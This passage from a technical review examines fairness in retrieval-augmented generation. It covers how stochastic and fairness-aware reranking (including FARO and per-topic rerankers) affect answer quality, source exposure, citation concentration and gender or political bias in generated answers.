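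The table shows how answer scores changed compared with a fixed ranking, for a classification task with academic papers (LaMP-1) and a writing task with news articles (LaMP-4). Scores run from 0 to 1, and the fixed rankings scored between 0.22 and 0.67. The changes are averages over the twelve models, and the last two columns count the statistically significant results among each row's 24 comparisons.

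| Disparity | Similar to rotating five places among | Change, papers | Change, news | Significant gains | Significant losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8–1.0 | 6 items | 0.00 | +0.02 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 7–8 items | +0.01 | +0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 9–12 items | −0.02 | +0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 13–25 items | −0.08 | +0.02 | 4 | 1 |
| Below 0.2 | More than 25 items | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0 | 21 |

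Mild rotation had almost no average effect on quality, while nearly random selection almost always lowered it. The largest significant gain was 0.11, which BM25 with the generator Flan-T5-XXL achieved on both tasks, from baselines of 0.531 for papers and 0.322 for news. Above a disparity of 0.2, the results include one significant loss, of 0.02, for the retriever Contriever with Flan-T5-Small, although Kim and Diaz write that every significant change in that range was an improvement.

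Most of the other comparisons above 0.2 are inconclusive, so they don't show that there was no loss. On the papers task, Flan-T5-Small had only 51 usable questions, and even a drop of 0.29 was not significant.

### Why could fairer rankings improve answers?

Kim and Diaz suggest that sampling may help by moving useful passages to better positions, removing distracting ones, or bringing in useful ones that the retriever had ranked too low. Better positioning seems the least likely explanation. Kim and Diaz deliberately chose generators and short prompts for which attention should be fairly even across positions, and Cuconasu and colleagues found that shuffling the same passages made no significant difference. Sampling more plausibly helps by changing which five passages enter the prompt.

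Weak initial rankings probably explain much of the improvement. Five of the ten significant gains came with BM25 and four with SPLADE, a learned variant of keyword search, but only one with Contriever, a dense retriever. BM25's ranking quality, measured by how much exposure went to useful items, rose at first as rankings became more random. On both tasks, the retrievers with the best ranking quality also had the largest drops in quality as exposure became more equal. None of the twelve systems had a separate reranker. A reranker might already have promoted the useful items that sampling found by chance.

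This can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the ten gains came with one generator, Flan-T5-XXL, which had gains with all three retrievers. Cuconasu and colleagues also found that stronger retrieval pipelines, including those with a reranker, return more distracting passages, so occasionally replacing one of these passages could help even a good system. An operator can test this by comparing a randomised weak ranking with a better fixed ranking, as well as with the original weak one.

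LaMP is also an easy test. About 31% of the items on the news task are useful, so five items chosen at random include an average of 1.5 useful ones. If only 2% of a web search pool were useful, the average would be 0.1. Each pool in LaMP comes from one user's history, so it is a poor stand-in for publishers competing for readers.

The table groups results by disparity, but a question with ten candidates can't have a disparity below 0.5, however random the ranking, so the rows may cover different questions. Kim and Diaz used unpaired significance tests for these comparisons, so some of the gains and losses may reflect easier or harder questions.

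In *Towards FairRAG*, this kind of rotation left the gender imbalance largely unchanged. When prompts asked GPT-4o-mini to name role models and influential people in various fields, women's pages received 12.5% of exposure with the fixed ranking and 9.4% with the stochastic one, but the difference was not significant. Women's pages made up 13.4% of the pages cited in answers with the fixed ranking and 11.0% with the stochastic one.

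### From the prompt to the answer

A passage can be in the prompt without affecting the answer. Kim and Diaz estimate which passages the generator used with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. They count a passage as used if it implies the answer. When retrieval was more equal, use was generally more equal too, but the generator used fewer of the passages.

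This measure can make a system look fairer than it is when the generator uses fewer passages. Suppose the prompt always contains the same five passages and the generator always uses the same two. Retrieval disparity is 1, but the published formula gives a usage disparity of 2/5 = 0.4, even though two sources have all the influence. Requiring a passage to imply the whole answer also suits short answers better than long ones, where each source may support only one sentence.

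*Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems* (Avula, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an answer uses each passage, sentence by sentence. Each sentence gets a centrality score, which is its average similarity to the other sentences in the answer. A passage's score is the sum of the scores of the sentences it implies. Suppose an answer has three sentences with scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60. The first passage implies the first two sentences, the second implies the third, and the third implies none. Their shares of exposure are then 71%, 29% and 0%, compared with 47%, 30% and 23% under the usual rank weights.

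The researchers, then at Amazon, wrote 368 open-ended questions about 46 topics from the TREC 2022 fairness track and compared each group's exposure with the track's targets. With 8, 16 and 32 passages in the prompt, answers were less fair than the rankings they were based on, although the gap narrowed with more passages. Fairer rankings led to fairer answers. Each extra 0.010 of unfairness in the ranking was associated with an extra 0.0097 in the answer with eight passages, and 0.0077 with 32.

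Some of this gap would appear even if the generator had no bias toward any source. Suppose a prompt contains four passages from each of two groups, and the answer uses two of the eight at random. Both will come from the same group 43% of the time. Avula and colleagues score each answer separately, so these chance imbalances count as unfairness. Comparing the results with random selection would show how much of the gap reflects bias toward some sources.

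Aspects of a list's composition other than its group balance also affected how fair the answers were. When rankings of eight passages had the same unfairness score of 0.02, answers scored about 0.019 with the dense reranker BGE and 0.030 with BM25. This difference was not significant with 16 or 32 passages. Larger generators tended to give fairer answers from the same passages, though with eight passages the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was less fair than the 1-billion-parameter one.

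Source labels can also affect attribution. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that adds authorship information to the documents and changes nothing else. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, summarise its finding that labelling documents as human-written or AI-generated can bias models towards the human-written ones. A reranker can't prevent this if the operator adds the labels after reranking.

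### Do all questions benefit equally?

Dehghan and McDonald's own experiment concerns the people who ask questions. They used Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history, and had two generators write articles from titles, or titles from articles, with ten retrieved examples in the prompt. They divided the questions into four groups by the article's popularity, and did the same separately for its age, the age of its topic and the first letter of its title. They measured accuracy with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the real text, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

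Retrieval raised average accuracy on both tasks, but the difference between the largest and smallest group gains ranged from 1.4 to 36.7 points. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote geography articles, the accuracy gap between popularity groups grew from 5.7 points without retrieval to about 15 with it. Gemma 2 9B's gap grew from 8.3 points to between 17 and 21. Retrieval sometimes narrowed gaps. When Gemma wrote geography titles, its popularity gap fell from 24.8 points to 14 or less.

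Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, since the geography set had only 144 questions, or about 36 per group. The first letter of a title should hardly matter, yet Gemma's gap between letter groups was 20.7 points when it wrote titles without retrieval. For articles with retrieval, the letter gap was 9–12 points, compared with 17–21 for popularity, so the popularity gap is probably at least partly real.

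The researchers then compared each group's accuracy with three quantities:

- exposure: how many of the retrieved documents came from the group
- utility: how much its documents improved answers when supplied one at a time
- attribution: how many of its documents implied the generated answer

The correlations were positive in some settings and negative in others, and usually had the same sign for all three quantities. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that negative correlations arise because groups that the generator handles badly on its own have more room to improve. That could explain why such groups gain more, but not why they would end up with higher accuracy than other groups.

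Each correlation covers only four groups, and with four groups a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance 8% of the time. Averaging over three retrievers helps only a little because all three search the same collection for the same questions. These results are a reason to check accuracy for each group, but they don't show that giving a group more exposure would improve answers to its questions.

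### What does a source gain?

A place in the prompt is worth little to a publisher unless the operator pays sources whenever it uses them, but it gives the passage a chance to influence the answer. The reranker directly controls which passages in the candidate pool get a place. If the generator uses a passage, the source's information or viewpoint reaches the reader, but without a citation the source gets neither credit nor visitors. The reranker affects use and citation only indirectly, by choosing which passages appear together in the prompt.

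A citation adds credit and a link, though few people may follow the link. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that people clicked on a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Many cited publishers depend on people visiting their pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that Google's AI summaries cited.

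A citation doesn't prove that the answer used the source, either. The same researchers split about 7,500 summaries into 98,020 claims and found that 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages whose text they could collect. Cited pages contradicted another 2.7%. Some of the missing claims may have come from social media and video pages, which the researchers did not collect.

AI search products distribute citations very unevenly across domains. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten products in March 2026. The share of a product's citations that went to the 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that one domain supplied 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's AI overviews, while the top domain in Google's Chinese-language overviews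 supplied 6.6%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the top 25 domains received 15.6% of citations from Copilot and 28–32% from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

Google's AI summaries spread citations more widely than its ordinary results spread links. Xu and colleagues found that the five most frequent sites received 20.0% of citations in the summaries, compared with 47.0% of links on the first page of results. On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in a summary did not appear on that page, so a publisher can't judge its exposure in AI answers from its search rank.

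Comparisons between audits are less reliable. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all domains receive equal citations and approaches 1 when a single domain receives nearly all of them. It reports 0.671 for Perplexity, while *Synthetic Sources?* reports 0.563. The audits used different questions, and *Don't Measure Once* covered only four consumer markets.

Concentration may be fair, because some sites have good answers to many questions. These figures don't measure a site's citations against its merit. The clearest warning sign is favouritism towards a company's own sites. Liu and colleagues found that Wenxin gave Baidu's sites 24.4% of its citations, 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other products. Doubao favoured sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance, by a similar factor. Outsiders can't tell whether the cause is the index, the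 reranker or the generator.

Some products already vary their sources from one run to the next. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated questions and compared pairs of ChatGPT answers that came from the same search query. In 64% of these pairs, the answers cited different domains. This variation doesn't ensure that sources get fair shares over time. An operator could work towards fair shares by counting each source's citations and raising underexposed sources in later rankings, as amortised fairness does with attention.

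## Does a fairer set of passages produce fairer answers?

Changing the passages changes which group the answers favour, but a balanced list doesn't guarantee balanced answers. The generator has its own bias, so an operator may need a list biased in the opposite direction. The right correction can also differ between topics.

### Measuring bias in answers

Many tests of output bias use questions with two equally good answers, such as a male and a female philosopher. Researchers score each answer +1 if it favours one group, −1 if it favours the other and 0 if it favours neither, then take the average. If 70 of 100 answers name the woman and 30 name the man, the average is 0.4 in favour of women. Zero is a sensible target only because the researchers chose equally good options.

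When a question has one right answer, researchers can compare accuracy between groups. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, asked Llama 3 8B which of two options from Wikipedia was relevant to a topic. When only one option was relevant, the model answered correctly this often:

| Relevant option | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A woman | 48.5% | 44.2% |
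| A man | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| From outside Europe | 48.7% | 38.2% |
| From Europe | 36.6% | 46.1% |

Retrieval opened a gender gap of almost four points and reversed the geographical gap.

### How far passages can move an answer

Wu and colleagues also asked questions for which both options, a man and a woman, were relevant. They put one passage about each person in the prompt and changed only the order. When the man's passage came first, correct answers naming only the man were 13.3 percentage points more common than those naming only the woman. When the woman's passage came first, the gap was 0.9 points, still in favour of men. Alternating the two orders would give both passages equal exposure but leave an average gap of about seven points.

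Although a passage's position usually has little effect on whether a recent generator finds a correct answer, in this test it strongly affected which of two correct answers the generator gave.

Retrieval can also introduce a bias that the generator barely showed without it. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions with a male and a female option. Without retrieval, the model scored −0.07, where −1 means always choosing the male option. With one retrieved passage, it scored −0.80, the same as the retriever. On political questions, retrieval reduced the model's liberal lean from −0.72 to −0.30. The biographies used for the gender questions were mostly about men, while the political collection had equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements.

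The most direct evidence comes from replacing the whole collection of passages. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) built a collection from 64,142 sentences, each either a stereotype or the reverse of one, such as "men don't know how to drive". They used questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, so the only unbiased answer was that nobody can tell. For example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary.

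The table shows the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of reversed ones for gender questions, with ten retrieved sentences in the prompt:

| Generator | No retrieval | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Reversed stereotypes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
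| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped sentences raised the score of all 16 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. For ten of them, the confidence intervals with and without retrieval didn't overlap. Reversed stereotypes lowered scores less reliably. Most models' scores fell, but o4-mini scored higher with them than without retrieval. That difference could be due to chance.

A prompt with ten stereotypes in a row is far more extreme than most searches would produce. The effect also shrank considerably when the question contained the answer. Biased passages therefore seem most dangerous when a question can't be answered from the facts given.

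### Bias with a cleaned collection

Removing biased documents helps, but answers may still be more biased than they would be without retrieval. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the share of biased documents in a collection from 0 to 100%. A 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. Even with no biased documents, retrieval increased bias in most categories of a question-answering test. It also widened the gap between boys and girls when models predicted whether American students had high or low reading scores.

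Hu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes a model more confident, so it picks a person where it would otherwise have replied "I do not know". Their clean documents may have encouraged this, because each was built from a question whose context settles the answer, followed by that answer. A prompt full of them contains many examples of naming somebody, which ordinary passages might not. The explanation fits the reading scores less well, because "high" and "low" were the only valid answers there.

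Bias also spread between subjects. GPT-4o's answers about race became more biased when the collection contained biased documents about nationality or sexual orientation, even though none of the documents about race were biased. Some other combinations reduced bias, and GPT-4o mini showed a different pattern. A filter or a DebiasRAG avoid set that covers only race could therefore miss documents that affect answers about race.

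An ordinary reranker had little effect on bias in these tests. This is unsurprising because it sorts passages by relevance, and a passage containing a stereotype can be highly relevant to a question about the group it describes.

### Offsetting the generator's bias

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how closely answers follow passages. They fine-tuned a small retriever repeatedly to produce versions that favoured men or women, or liberal or conservative views, to different degrees. For each of the two subjects, they connected 20 versions to six generators and supplied one passage per question. As the passages' bias increased, the answers' bias rose roughly in a straight line:

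output bias = s × passage bias + b

The slope s is the generator's sensitivity to bias in the passages. The constant b is the output bias that remains when the passages are balanced. Output bias is therefore zero when the passage bias equals −b/s.

Suppose b is −0.3, a lean towards liberal answers, and s is 0.6. With balanced passages, the answers have a bias of −0.3. Reducing that to zero requires passages with a bias of 0.5 in the conservative direction, so 75% of them must be conservative. If s is only 0.2, the required bias is 1.5, which is impossible because even an all-conservative list has a bias of 1. The operator would then have to change the generator or correct its output, as Haque and colleagues do by adjusting logits.

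For gender, all six generators needed passages with a bias of 0.32 to 0.38 towards women. If every passage is about either a man or a woman, that means 66–69% of them are about women. The original retriever had a bias of 0.25 towards men. For politics, five generators needed a bias of 0.04 to 0.53 towards conservative passages. The sixth, Gemma 2 27B, needed passages that leaned slightly liberal. It had no measurable political bias without retrieval, and the passages had little effect on it.

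An operator needs to measure b with passages in the prompt rather than by testing the generator without retrieval. Llama 3.1 405B had a strong liberal bias of −0.81 on its own but needed a passage bias of only 0.04. If its sensitivity is at most 1, b must be between −0.04 and 0. A passage in the prompt seems to replace much of the model's own lean.

Offsetting the generator's bias can conflict with fair exposure. In the example above, liberal publishers would get only a quarter of the places even if their passages were just as relevant, because of a bias in a model they have nothing to do with. Readers might get more balanced answers, but those publishers could reasonably complain.

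### Setting the mix of groups at each rank

Fine-tuning a retriever many times is slow, and the resulting bias is hard to control precisely. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues use a reranker instead. They divide the collection into two groups, one of them conservative, and retrieve the most relevant passage from each. The reranker picks one of the two at random. If it picks the conservative passage with probability m, the expected passage bias is 2m − 1, so a probability of 0.75 gives a bias of 0.5. The method needs no training, but every passage must have a group label.

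FARO, the method in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extends this to several passages. Each rank p has its own probability mₚ, and the predicted output bias is a weighted sum:

output bias = b + Σₚ wₚ × (2mₚ − 1)

The weight wₚ measures how strongly the group of the passage at rank p affects the answer. If w₁ is 0.4, w₂ is 0.2 and b is −0.1, putting a conservative passage first and a liberal one second gives a predicted bias of −0.1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.1. Reversing the passages gives −0.3.

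To estimate the weights, the researchers ran the generator with many different mixes and fitted a linear regression. They tried six probabilities per rank with two passages, four with three passages and three with five passages. Five passages give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so 200 political questions require 48,600 answers from each generator. The operator must repeat the estimation for each generator and number of passages.

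To test the model, they fitted it on four fifths of the combinations and predicted the output bias for the rest. For politics, it explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in output bias. It was equally accurate for gender with two passages, but with five it explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma 2 9B. Some weights for gender were negative with five passages, so a woman's biography at that rank was associated with slightly more answers naming men. The model gives each passage a separate effect, so it can't represent one passage confirming or contradicting another.

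### Choosing the passages

Once it has the weights, FARO can choose real passages instead of probabilities. It aims to maximise

total relevance − λ × (output bias)²

where λ sets how heavily bias counts. Output bias is an average over all questions, so the best list for one question depends on the lists for all the others. Searching every combination would be hopeless for 200 questions with 20 candidates each.

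FARO replaces the squared penalty with a fixed price, μ, per unit of bias. This works as an approximation because a square is the highest of a family of straight lines:

z² = max over θ of (2θz − θ²)

Each value of θ gives one line and therefore one price, μ = 2λθ. With the price fixed, the objective separates into one problem per question. If there are |Q| questions, a passage at rank p is worth

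relevance − (μ / |Q|) × wₚ × a

where a is +1 for a conservative passage and −1 for a liberal one. For each question, FARO must assign candidates to ranks so that these values have the highest total. This is a standard assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.

For example, suppose that answers lean liberal, there are 200 questions and μ is −10. The rank weights are 0.4 and 0.2. A conservative passage then gains 0.02 at rank 1 and 0.01 at rank 2, while a liberal one loses the same amounts. For one question, the candidates are two liberal passages, L1 and L2, with relevance 0.86 and 0.85, and a conservative passage, C, with relevance 0.84:

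| Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Total relevance | Sum of wₚ × a | Adjusted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | L2 | 1.71 | −0.6 | 1.68 |
| L1 | C | 1.70 | −0.2 | 1.69 |
| C | L1 | 1.70 | +0.2 | 1.71 |

FARO selects the last row. The last two rows have the same total relevance because the objective counts a passage's relevance equally at every rank. Reordering the chosen passages therefore doesn't lower the total, whereas it can lower the score under DCG.

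The researchers tried 81 fairness weights between −20 and 20. Each weight produces a complete set of lists with a predicted output bias and a total relevance. FARO keeps the sets whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1 and picks the most relevant one. Like other methods that use weighted sums, it can miss combinations where the relevance-fairness frontier curves inward, because no weight would select them.

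### FARO's gains and failures

The researchers tested four open models on political and gender questions with two, three or five passages, and measured the bias of the answers. In the table, negative scores mean a lean towards liberal views or towards men. A relevance of 1 means the system chose the most relevant of the 20 candidates, and 0 means it chose the least relevant.

| Questions | Generator | Passages | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance after |
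| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Politics | Mistral 7B | 3 | −0.36 | 0.04 | 0.910 |
| Politics | Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | −0.38 | 0.14 | 0.824 |
| Politics | Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.809 |
| Politics | Gemma 2 9B | 5 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 |
| Gender | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.885 |
| Gender | Gemma 2 9B | 2 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 0.836 |
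| Gender | Gemma 2 9B | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.972 |
| Gender | Mistral 7B | 5 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.912 |

Measured bias was within the limit of 0.1 in 17 of the 24 tests. Llama's political bias almost disappeared with hardly any loss of relevance, probably because the first passages influence Llama most and FARO can reorder them freely. Qwen has a stronger liberal lean, so offsetting it required passages that were less relevant. Correcting gender bias also tended to reduce relevance more because the collection had fewer biographies of women.

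Gemma's political bias barely moved because FARO kept virtually the same top passages, as the relevance of 1.000 shows. FARO had predicted that these passages would already keep the bias within the limit, but the measured bias was slightly outside it. On gender questions, Gemma did respond to the passages, and its political answers fitted the linear model well in the earlier test.

FARO searches for the most relevant lists within the bias limit, so the predicted bias of the lists it chooses tends to be just under that limit. A small prediction error can then push the measured bias over it. An operator who needs a bias below 0.1 could set the predicted limit at 0.05, and should still check a sample of real answers.

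The researchers also tried linear programming. It usually kept slightly more relevance, but found no solution for Qwen on politics with three or five passages. This is puzzling, because the program allows every list that FARO can choose. If FARO's lists met the predicted limit, as the paper reports, the program should have had a solution too. The difference may come from how the researchers implemented the two methods, so this is weak evidence that FARO can solve problems that linear programming can't.

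### Forced choices and refusals

FARO's tests are easier to control than ordinary conversations. Each question offers two answers, A and B, and the prompt instructs the generator to choose one "based on the CONTEXT". This probably makes the generator follow the passages more closely than it would when writing freely. An open-ended answer could also present both views. Since neither option is wrong, the tests can't show whether the less relevant passages made answers less accurate.

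Refusals make the bias scores harder to interpret because each one counts as zero. Without retrieval, Mistral refused every gender question and got a perfect score of 0. With one passage, it refused fewer than 1% of them and scored −0.78. The passage may have added a bias, revealed one that the refusals had hidden, or done both.

A model that often refuses can look less biased than it is. With five passages and no correction, Gemma scored −0.42 on gender and Llama scored −0.66, but Gemma refused 54% of the questions and Llama refused none. On the questions it answered, Gemma scored about −0.90, which means it named the man 95% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

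*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that a refusal isn't evidence of fairness and recommends reading the score alongside the refusal rate. But its tables give refusal rates only for the original lists, so some of the change in Gemma's score after reranking could come from a different number of refusals. The results for Llama and Qwen are easier to interpret because neither refused any question before reranking.

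### Opposite biases on different topics

FARO controls the average over all questions, so a bias towards men on one topic can cancel a bias towards women on another. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) found this with Llama 3 8B in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Each of their questions names a man and a woman who are both correct answers, so the right reply is "Both". Overall, the system named only the man 9.3% of the time and only the woman 9.2%. But it favoured men by 2.1 points on actors and filmmakers, and women by 3.6 points on human rights.

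They therefore measure the gap for each topic, ignore its direction and average the results. For nine topics in RoMQA, a set of questions with several correct answers, this mean absolute disparity was 0.0169, or 1.7 percentage points. If they had kept the directions, opposite gaps would have partly cancelled out and the average would have been only 0.6 points.

To reduce the disparity, they train a separate version of the reranker for each topic:

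1. They measure which gender the system favours on the topic. For actors and filmmakers, it favours men, so the correction must favour women.
2. For each question, the retriever returns 30 passages. The generator reads each passage alone and answers the question five times.
3. They compare passages that led the generator to name one of the two people at least once. If one passage led it to name the woman four times out of five and another never did, the first becomes the preferred passage.
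4. They train the reranker to score preferred passages higher. A penalty keeps the new scores close to the original ones.
5. They try several training settings and keep the one with the smallest disparity on separate validation data, provided that accuracy on the topic falls by no more than half a point.

Each version's changed parameters amount to less than 0.5% of the reranker's total, so storing one version per topic takes little space. The method needs the gender of the people in the training questions, but it doesn't need gender labels for passages, because the generator's replies show which person each passage supports.

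The researchers trained the rerankers on RoMQA, then tested them there and on questions made from the TREC 2022 fair ranking data:

| System | RoMQA: disparity | RoMQA: accuracy | TREC: disparity | TREC: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reranker | 0.0169 | 55.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Gender-balanced top five | 0.0193 | 55.4% | 0.0112 | 92.1% |
| Retriever trained towards one gender | 0.0162 | 54.3% | 0.0143 | 89.9% |
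| One reranker per topic | 0.0083 | 55.2% | 0.0094 | 90.2% |

Using a separate reranker for each topic halved the disparity on RoMQA and reduced it by 40% on TREC, with no loss of overall accuracy. A single reranker trained on the same comparisons for all topics slightly increased the RoMQA disparity, to 0.0175, because it shifted rankings in the direction that most topics needed. Training a separate retriever for each topic lowered the RoMQA disparity to 0.0118 without using the generator's replies. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting each topic in its own direction.

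These results cover only topics where the system favoured the same gender on the validation and test data. Park and colleagues began the final selection with 16 topics and dropped seven where the favoured gender differed. On those topics, their method would have had no reliable direction in which to correct. The RoMQA test also reuses the training questions with different people as answers, so the TREC result is better evidence that the correction works on new questions.

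### Why balancing worked on one dataset but not the other

A gender-balanced top five increased the disparity on RoMQA but reduced it on TREC. Park and colleagues suggest that the results differ because balancing replaced different kinds of documents. Every RoMQA document is about a person, so balancing may mostly have replaced a document about one unrelated person with a document about another. On TREC, 32% of the top five places held documents that were not about a person. Balancing could fill those places with biographies, which are more likely to help with a question about two people. The rise in accuracy from 89.9% to 92.1% fits this explanation.

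The retrieval results also suggest why there was little to gain on RoMQA. For every topic, the man's and the woman's articles each reached the top five at least 85% of the time. The woman's article did so more often on eight of the nine topics, yet the system favoured the man on four. Its bias must therefore have come partly from how the generator used the passages, which balancing the other people on the list would not address.

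*Towards FairRAG* reports a much closer connection between passages and answers. It asked GPT-4o-mini for influential people in various fields, with five passages in the prompt. Besides the standard and stochastic rankings described earlier, it tested two rankers that take gender into account:

| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited pages | Correctly cited entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
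| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Balanced number of women and men | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Stochastic with an exposure target | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The last ranker tracks women's share of exposure while it builds the list and adjusts the chance of selecting each group to bring that share towards 50%.

The task probably explains most of the difference from the RoMQA result. The prompt allowed GPT-4o-mini to name only people in the passages, and every question asked for several people. If the prompt contains five biographies, a good answer can list all five people, so changing the passages changes the answer. In RoMQA, the question names the two people, so adding a biography of another woman changes the balance of the passages without adding a possible answer.

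The size of the original imbalance also matters. In *Towards FairRAG*, women had 12.5% of the exposure with the standard ranker, so there was a lot to correct. The RoMQA disparity was less than two percentage points before any correction. *Towards FairRAG* also averages its results over all fields, so opposite biases in different fields could cancel out.

With the last ranker, answers overshot the target, and women made up 63% of cited pages. The paper attributes this to the generator favouring certain sources. Another possible reason is that the paper measured exposure with DCG weights, although the generator reads all five passages. Women at ranks 2, 3 and 4 have 53% of the weighted exposure but 60% of the places. If the generator uses every passage, its answer will reflect the number of women on the list more closely than their ranks.

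That ranker also reduced correct citations from 86.5% to 61.0%, while balancing the number of women and men did not reduce them. The ranker got much closer to equal exposure, but it did so by promoting less relevant pages. For lists of people, an operator could try balancing the places first, then check whether the answers are still uneven.

### Changing the generator

Corrections based on one generator's answers may not suit another. On questions about actors and filmmakers, Llama 3 8B favoured men by 2.1 points, while Llama 3 70B favoured women by 1.8. A reranker trained to offset the smaller model's bias would push the larger one further towards women. When Park and colleagues repeated the training for other models, the disparity fell from 0.0302 to 0.0202 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.0092 to 0.0063 for Qwen2.5 7B. Both reductions were about a third, compared with half for the model they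 studied most.

FARO and the topic-level rerankers were developed and tested on open models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In broader bias tests, Zhang and colleagues included o4-mini and Hu and colleagues included Qwen3, both from 2025. The o4-mini result suggests that reasoning models can still follow stereotyped passages, but it doesn't provide the rank weights or topic directions that a reranker would need. An operator who switches to a newer generator should measure these on the new model before reusing an old correction.

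## What can reranking not repair?

A fairness rule depends on the candidate pool, the group labels and the relevance scores, so an error in any of these carries over into the reranked list. Even when the list has no such errors, its readers still make the final choice.

### Too few passages to choose from

Suppose a pool of 20 passages contains only one from group B, and the target gives B half of the top five. That would take two or three B passages, but a reranker can supply only one. Putting it first gives B 34% of the exposure under DCG weights, but the generator still receives one B passage out of five. The operator could meet the target by passing on only two passages, one from each group, but this would leave out three passages that may have held useful evidence.

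Checks on the finished list can miss the shortage of B passages. The list passes the uncorrected FA\*IR test if the one B passage is in the top four. If the target is instead B's share of the pool, which is 5%, B looks over-represented.

A larger pool helps if the retriever ranks more B passages further down. If one candidate in 20 is still from B, the operator needs about 40 candidates to get two B passages and 60 to get three. The extra B passages may be less relevant, or the retriever may have scored them too low.

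The same limit applies to long lists. *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results* (Jänich, 2025) calculates how much exposure a group can get in a list of 100 documents. Five documents get 4% of the available exposure (0.76) at the bottom of the list and 14% (2.95) at the top. To get half, a group needs at least 37 documents, even if they take all the highest ranks.

An operator can also look for documents that the retriever rarely returns for any query. A document's retrievability is its expected reciprocal rank within a cut-off, so a low score means that readers are seldom shown it. *T-Retrievability* (Chang, Meng and Ganguly, 2025) measures retrievability by topic, because a document on an obscure subject would be expected to appear for fewer queries.

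### When random order increases inequality

Random ordering gives every passage in one pool the same expected exposure, but some sources appear in many more pools than others. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Random Isn't Always Fair*, illustrate the problem with ten readers and ten sources. Each reader has a pool of four sources and looks only at the first result. One source is in all ten pools, but it is the least relevant candidate in seven of them. Sorting by relevance happens to put every source first exactly once:

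| Sources | Pools each appears in | Views, sorted | Expected views, random | Expected views, weighted by rarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 10 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| Three | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10–1.12 |
| Six | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91–0.99 |

This can happen in practice when a system fills small pools with popular items. In RAG, general encyclopaedia pages could have a similar advantage.

The last column applies a correction that Bower and colleagues propose. It draws each ranking at random, with a passage's chance of selection proportional to

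α × exp(β × relevance) + 1 / (W + α)

where W is the number of pools that contain the passage. A large α favours relevance, while an α near zero favours passages that appear in few pools. The table sets both α and β to zero. The method needs no group labels or retraining, but it does need an estimate of W, which can change as queries change.

In a simulation with 1,000 items, Bower and colleagues made ten low-relevance items far more likely to enter a pool. With random ordering, the most-viewed 1% of items received more than 20% of all views. Ordinary Plackett-Luce sampling could reduce this share to 6%, and their new method reduced it to 2%. However, an item that appears in only one pool can get at most one view, whatever the weights. The researchers acknowledge that severe imbalance may require changing the pools.

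### Retrieving enough from each group

An operator can change the pools by having the retriever select the best passages from each group separately. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, Wang and Joachims (2022) set a target for the average number of relevant items per group, then find the smallest selection that meets it.

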